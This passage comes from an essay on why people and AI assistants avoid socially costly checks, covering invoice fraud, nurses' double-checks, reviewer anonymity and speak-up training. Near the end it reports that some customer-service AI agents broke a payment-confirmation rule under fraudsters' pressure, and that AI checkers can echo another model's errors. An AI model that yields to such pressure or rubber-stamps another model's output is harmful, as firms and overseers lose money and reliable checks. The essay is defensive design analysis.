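Polite corrections caused the least anger, felt the least threatening and were the most persuasive, although participants found them dull. Dullness matters little when the question is about a bank account. The chatbot that let its criticism slip annoyed people about as much as the direct one, which suggests that an assistant shouldn't hint at a suspicion and then take it back.

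Even the direct chatbot caused only mild anger, well below the middle of the scale. But the participants were acting out plans the researchers had given them, and might have minded more if the chatbot had criticised their own dinner plans. The polite chatbot also sometimes gave a reason, such as reducing the user's carbon footprint, while the direct examples gave none. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from the reasons rather than the politeness.

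The two experiments seem to conflict on indirect language, which made Mott and colleagues' robot less effective but Cox and colleagues' chatbot more persuasive. One explanation is that only the chatbot's users were entitled to make the decision. People have a right to choose their own dinner, so a suggestion respects their freedom, but Riley has no right to Sam's pay code, so the robot needs to refuse clearly. The invoice is closer to the pay code, because the money belongs to the firm, not the person giving the instruction.

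Neither experiment tested the most relevant case, in which a machine questions someone who has done nothing wrong. Riley knew his requests were improper, and Cox and colleagues' participants knew their plans went against advice. Honest users may react worse, as managers with sound accounts did in Eutsler and colleagues' study when an auditor doubted them.

### Wording the question

An assistant that has decided to ask can make its question less insulting by giving a reason, citing a general rule or offering a choice. These are invented examples for the invoice:

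| Approach | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reason | "This account doesn't match the one we have on file. I'll pay as soon as the supplier confirms the change." |
| General rule | "I confirm every change of bank details with the supplier before I pay." |
| Choice | "I can contact the supplier using the details we hold, or another director can approve this. Which would you prefer?" |

When the assistant gives a reason for its doubt, an honest user can see that the doubt is about the account rather than his character, and he has something specific to correct. A fraudster also learns what he needs to explain away. That does little harm if the supplier has to confirm the change, but it would be risky if the assistant accepted the user's explanation instead.

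Citing a rule that applies to everyone implies even less about the user, and it fits the response that Mott and colleagues' participants found most appropriate. Some users may still resent the question, since citing auditing standards didn't significantly reduce resentment among Eutsler and colleagues' participants. The rule also has to be true, so an assistant that questions only the 2 per cent of honest users it flags can't tell them that it asks everyone. OpenAI forbids its models to tell even white lies to make people feel better. The invoice assistant could truthfully cite a rule if it confirmed every change of bank details, including those that looked innocent.

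Some evidence supports offering users a choice. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found a direct request less threatening, and were more likely to comply, if it ended with a reminder that they were free to refuse. Such a reminder suits advice about diet, but telling users they are free to skip a fraud check would defeat its purpose. The assistant should still require the user to confirm the payment, but let them choose how.

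Softening a refusal too much can also invite people to try again. Another study, by Johnson and others and cited by Cox and colleagues, found that people who turned down a friend's request with words such as "could" or "should" seemed polite but didn't necessarily stop the friend from asking again. If an assistant says "I'm not sure I could pay this just yet," the user might push harder. "I'll pay as soon as the supplier confirms" is just as courteous and leaves less to argue about.

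Asking earlier can help too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline and asks whether the plan sounds right. The user answers one question at the start instead of approving each flight and hotel, and the assistant has no reason yet to suspect anyone. Similarly, the invoice assistant could ask the firm on its first day who may approve a new bank account and how to reach them.

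## What gets checks done despite the social cost?

Some measures make a check routine, so that it doesn't imply anything about the person being checked. For example, a firm can decide in advance who must confirm a new bank account, so that its staff don't have to decide whom to doubt. Other measures hide who is doubting or make doubting part of someone's job.

### Checking everyone, or a random few

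A check offends when the other person can infer suspicion from it. Suppose a clerk is suspicious of 2 per cent of the payment requests she receives. If she queries only those, the senders can tell that she suspects them. Querying every request avoids this, because the senders can no longer infer suspicion from a query.

Random audits fall in between. If the clerk queries all the suspicious requests and a random share of the rest, the chance that a query reflects suspicion is

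$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,r}$$

where q is the share of requests she finds suspicious and r is the share of the others that she queries at random. With q at 2 per cent:

| Share of other requests queried at random | Queries per 100 requests | Chance that a query reflects suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% |
| 10% | 12 | 17% |
| 50% | 51 | 4% |
| All | 100 | 2% |

Querying one request in ten at random gives the clerk most of the protection she would get from querying everyone, for about an eighth of the work. But it catches only a tenth of the frauds that look innocent. It also protects her only if people believe the selection is random. If she never picks directors at random, a director who gets a query will know that she found the request suspicious.

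The standard universal check on payments is the call-back, in which staff phone the supplier before acting on any change of bank details. The US-based Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 finance staff and found that email fraud of this kind had affected 74 per cent of organisations in 2025. One respondent's accounts team called to confirm a client's new details, but used the phone number in the fraudster's email. The firm lost nothing, because a system error first sent the money to the old account and a later wire transfer to the fraudster's account was rejected.

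At another organisation, a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which passed every approval step. The scammer also asked staff to change the supplier's bank details, and they did so before the treasury department could confirm the request. More approvals would have helped little unless an approver had contacted the supplier by another route.

Banks can make a similar check without anyone having to ask a question. Since October 2025, banks in 41 European countries have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number on every digital European transfer, according to *IBAN-Name Check*, from the Dutch payments association Betaalvereniging. *IBAN-name check*, from the consultancy Strategy&, reports that domestic invoice fraud fell significantly at a Dutch bank after it introduced such a check. Fraudsters moved to cross-border payments, which suggests that the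 check worked but displaced some of the fraud.

### When the check becomes a ritual

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before giving them to a patient. Because the check is compulsory, a nurse who asks for it isn't admitting doubt, and the colleague who does it isn't accusing anyone.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of the checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In 92.5 per cent of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse had shared information that could influence the other, such as the expected answer.

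These compulsory checks were not significantly linked to fewer errors. The comparison was mainly between primed checks and 231 doses with an incomplete check or none, so it gives little idea of how well independent checks would work. Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for the double-checked doses. Nurses may check more attentively when they have chosen to, but those who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general.

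A nurse interviewed for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, explained why a required second check can seem pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The researchers called the second check "performative at best", but managers had refused to drop it for oral medicines.

*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. A signature would not have shown how many steps they had done. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48 per cent did.

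Making a check compulsory doesn't remove the effect of rank. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a drug that a senior nurse has prepared. The rule gets the junior nurse to look at the drug, but she still has to speak up if it's wrong. Each nurse may also be less careful because she expects the other to catch any mistake.

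Even when double-checks reduce errors, they can take a lot of time. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At that rate, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one error. In the children's hospital, each double-check took 6.4 minutes, so preventing one error would take roughly 124 hours. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different hospitals, but it shows why a firm might reserve compulsory checks for its riskiest decisions.

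### Hiding who is asking

People may find it easier to raise a doubt if nobody knows it is theirs. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Three or four reviewers wrote independent reviews of each paper, then discussed it in an online forum. A more senior "meta-reviewer" made the final decision. The researchers randomly divided papers and reviewers into two groups. Reviewers of the same paper could see each other's names in one group but not in the other.

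| Result | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per reviewer for each paper | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Posts by junior reviewers | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Posts by senior reviewers | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Politeness of posts, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.71 |
| Decision closest to a senior reviewer's first score | 40% | 50% |
| Decision closest to a junior reviewer's first score | 29% | 25% |

The last two rows cover only papers with both junior and senior reviewers, and leave out ties between them.

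Anonymity didn't lead junior reviewers to post more. The overall rise in posts fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051) and came almost entirely from senior reviewers. Hiding names also didn't make people ruder, as some conference organisers had feared it would. That result is less certain, because a language model scored the politeness and its repeated scores for the same post agreed only moderately. In a survey after the discussions, reviewers whose names were hidden felt no more comfortable disagreeing than the others did.

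Hiding reviewers' names seemed to make seniority count for less (p = 0.04). The meta-reviewers could see every reviewer's name in both groups, so the difference probably arose in the discussion. But the trial didn't measure whether this improved the decisions, and a senior reviewer's opinion may deserve extra weight.

The junior reviewers may have had little left to hide, because they had written down their criticisms before the discussion began. The papers' authors didn't know who the reviewers were in either group, so the trial is evidence about disagreeing with fellow reviewers, and much weaker evidence about whether anonymity helps someone challenge an author face to face.

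It would also be hard to keep Dana anonymous. If she is the only person who remembers the 6 per cent figure, her colleague will guess who sent an unsigned question about it. Her firm could instead copy the earlier part of the process and have every reviewer write down their concerns before anyone praises the report. Dana would then have recorded her doubt before she knew it contradicted a senior colleague.

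### Making challenge a duty

After accidents in which crew members had failed to challenge a captain, airlines began to train crews to speak up and captains to listen, in programmes now known as crew resource management. When everyone expects first officers to point out problems, captains take less offence when they do, and first officers have to explain themselves if they stay silent.

In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of this training. They found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but they couldn't establish whether it had made flying safer. Serious accidents are rare, and airlines have improved much else at the same time.

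The two-challenge rule covers what to do if a first objection fails. Human-factors experts developed it for airline crews, according to *Tool*, a guide from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality agency. In the medical version, a person who has asked for clarification and still fears for the patient should challenge again.

In *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a stronger version that lets someone take over a colleague's duties if the colleague fails to respond to two challenges in a row. The person first expresses curiosity, then concern, and reports the problem to someone in authority if neither works.

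The rule's wording affects which situations it covers. On the Air Florida flight, the first officer questioned the instruments more than once, and the captain responded by disagreeing. A rule that applies only when a colleague doesn't respond wouldn't have covered this. The medical version would have, because it applies when the response hasn't settled the concern, though the crew had only seconds to use it.

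An organisation can also appoint a critic to argue against a proposal. Colleagues can't take the criticism personally, since the critic would have found fault with anyone's work, but for the same reason they may not take it seriously. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissenters stimulated better thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. Dana's firm might do better to give the job to someone who already has doubts, and to require a written answer to each objection.

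### Willingness to speak up and actual behaviour

Hospitals have borrowed much of this training, but researchers have often measured whether staff feel able to speak up instead of whether they do. The review *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* found two studies in which trainee doctors' behaviour improved and three in which more people felt able to speak up. *Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses* (Lee, De Gagne and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies. All assessed what nurses had learned, but only two measured the effect on their behaviour at work, and none measured the effect on patients.

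Studies summarised by O'Donovan and McAuliffe show that training can change how staff feel about speaking up without changing what they do. After a three-hour course for 809 hospital staff, 75 per cent said they were no longer afraid to ask questions when something seemed wrong. But in a study of 110 newly qualified doctors, a 90-minute session improved attitudes towards speaking up to seniors without changing how the doctors acted in exercises with actors.

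Some training appears to change behaviour. Forty trainee anaesthetists went through a simulated case, discussed it, learned the two-challenge rule and then tried a second case. The share who challenged a senior anaesthetist by stating a concern and asking for his view rose from 16 to 72 per cent. The share who challenged a surgeon this way rose from 29 to 67 per cent. Their challenges to nurses didn't improve, perhaps because rank hadn't been what held them back. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

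*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) reports a stricter test with fully qualified anaesthetists in Boston. Researchers randomly assigned 35 of them to take a 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation and 36 to take it afterwards. The simulation gave them reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop did not significantly affect whether they spoke up to any of the three.

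Participants most often said they held back because they were unsure about the problem, but they also mentioned respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. Knowing the person well was among both the most common obstacles and the most common aids, so closeness may make it harder to challenge someone in some cases and easier in others.

The content of training also seems to matter. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that trainee anaesthetists who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had received general teamwork training. In pooled results for nurses, the rate of speaking up about errors rose from 38 per cent before assertiveness training to 78 per cent after it, although the first figure is very uncertain.

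These results suggest that training can teach people how to challenge a superior, at least in a simulation soon afterwards, but it is less clear that the effect lasts. Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026) write in *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’* that reviews have repeatedly found the gains modest, uneven and hard to sustain. They interviewed 17 healthcare professionals in Dubai, and some, mostly trainee doctors, described speaking up as a threat to their professional survival. Training doesn't remove that threat, because a consultant can still write a trainee a bad reference.

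### Designing reviews of AI output

Dana's difficulty is that she has to ask her colleague for the source. If the firm required its AI system to attach a source to every figure, she could open the source without telling anyone. Suppose the effort of opening it is worth £5, and that doing so is as likely to expose an error as asking her colleague. In the rule for when to check, the benefit would still be £40, but the cost would fall from £45 to £5.

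In an experiment with the AI system Theta, links to sources helped some users avoid its wrong answers. But nobody had vouched for Theta, so the experiment only shows that sources help people who have no social reason to skip a check. The idea that sources would help Dana even more rests on an analogy with auditors, who followed up their suspicions more readily when they didn't have to face the client.

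Software can also run checks before a reviewer sees the work. It might compare each defect rate with the supplier's published figures, or test a program's code, and attach the results. As with the banks' name check, nobody has to ask for this. But standard tests missed the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, so the results should list what was checked. Otherwise, passing results can make the untested parts look safe too.

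A second AI model can act as the checker, but it needs to work independently. If it reads the first model's answer and reasoning before reaching its own answer, its check resembles the nurses' primed check. The check would be closer to independent if the second model found the defect rate from the original documents before the two answers were compared. This argument is by analogy with the nurses, though models' tendency to agree with each other's mistakes makes it more plausible.

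Human reviewers have the same problem, because they usually see the AI's answer first. An approval screen could hide the 2 per cent, ask Dana to enter the rate from the supplier's document, and then show whether the two match. Entering the rate would be harder to fake than ticking a box marked "I have checked the figures".

A related design worked in an experiment with AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own decision before seeing its advice, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to request it. These people were less likely to follow bad advice than those who saw a recommendation with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chooses review software by how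 much its staff like it may pick a less effective one.

The experiment tested whether people thought for themselves, and social cost played little part in it. An approval screen might also help Dana by giving her something to blame. "The system won't let me sign this off without a source" is easier to say to a senior colleague than "I don't believe your figure". Researchers could test this by telling reviewers that a colleague had approved an AI's report, then comparing an ordinary approval button with a screen that requires a source from everyone.

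### Confirming every high-stakes instruction

The invoice assistant could confirm every change of bank details with the supplier, using the contact details on file, before paying. Because the check would apply whoever made the request, a fraudster couldn't avoid it by sounding important.

Most of the customer-service agents in Basta and colleagues' tests followed such a rule under pressure, but the weakest sometimes broke it. A firm can guard against this by building the rule into its payment software, so that it blocks payments to a new account until it has a record of the supplier's confirmation. The model then couldn't send the money even if a fraudster had completely deceived it.

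These tests show that models can follow a confirmation rule, but not how much fraud the rule would prevent or how honest users would feel about it. The evidence on those questions comes from call-backs and bank name checks between people and firms. Both practices suggest that the assistant should get confirmation from a source the user can't control.

The rule should also cover few enough actions that people keep paying attention to it. The firm could limit confirmations to new accounts and unusually large payments, and check a random sample of the rest without interrupting anyone. The sample would show how often the assistant makes mistakes, which staff can't learn by checking only payments that look odd.

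### When awkwardness isn't the obstacle

None of these measures gives a reviewer more time. Suppose Dana has so many reports to review that asking about one figure takes effort she values at £60. The expected benefit of asking is still £40, so she won't ask even if the social cost falls to zero. If the check were compulsory, she would have to do something, but she would probably do the quickest thing that counted as a check.

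Lack of skill is just as hard to fix this way. If Dana can't interpret the supplier's data and her chance of spotting an error falls from 80 to 20 per cent, the expected benefit of checking drops to £10, less than the £15 of effort it takes. In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment, people accepted many wrong answers even though they could check in private.

An organisation can get some idea of whether social cost is the problem by seeing whether staff skip private checks too. If they rarely open sources that are one click away, it should look first at their workload, training and whether they see any reason to doubt the AI. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses often skipped the second check because they were busy or no second nurse was available. They recommend keeping compulsory double-checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them properly.
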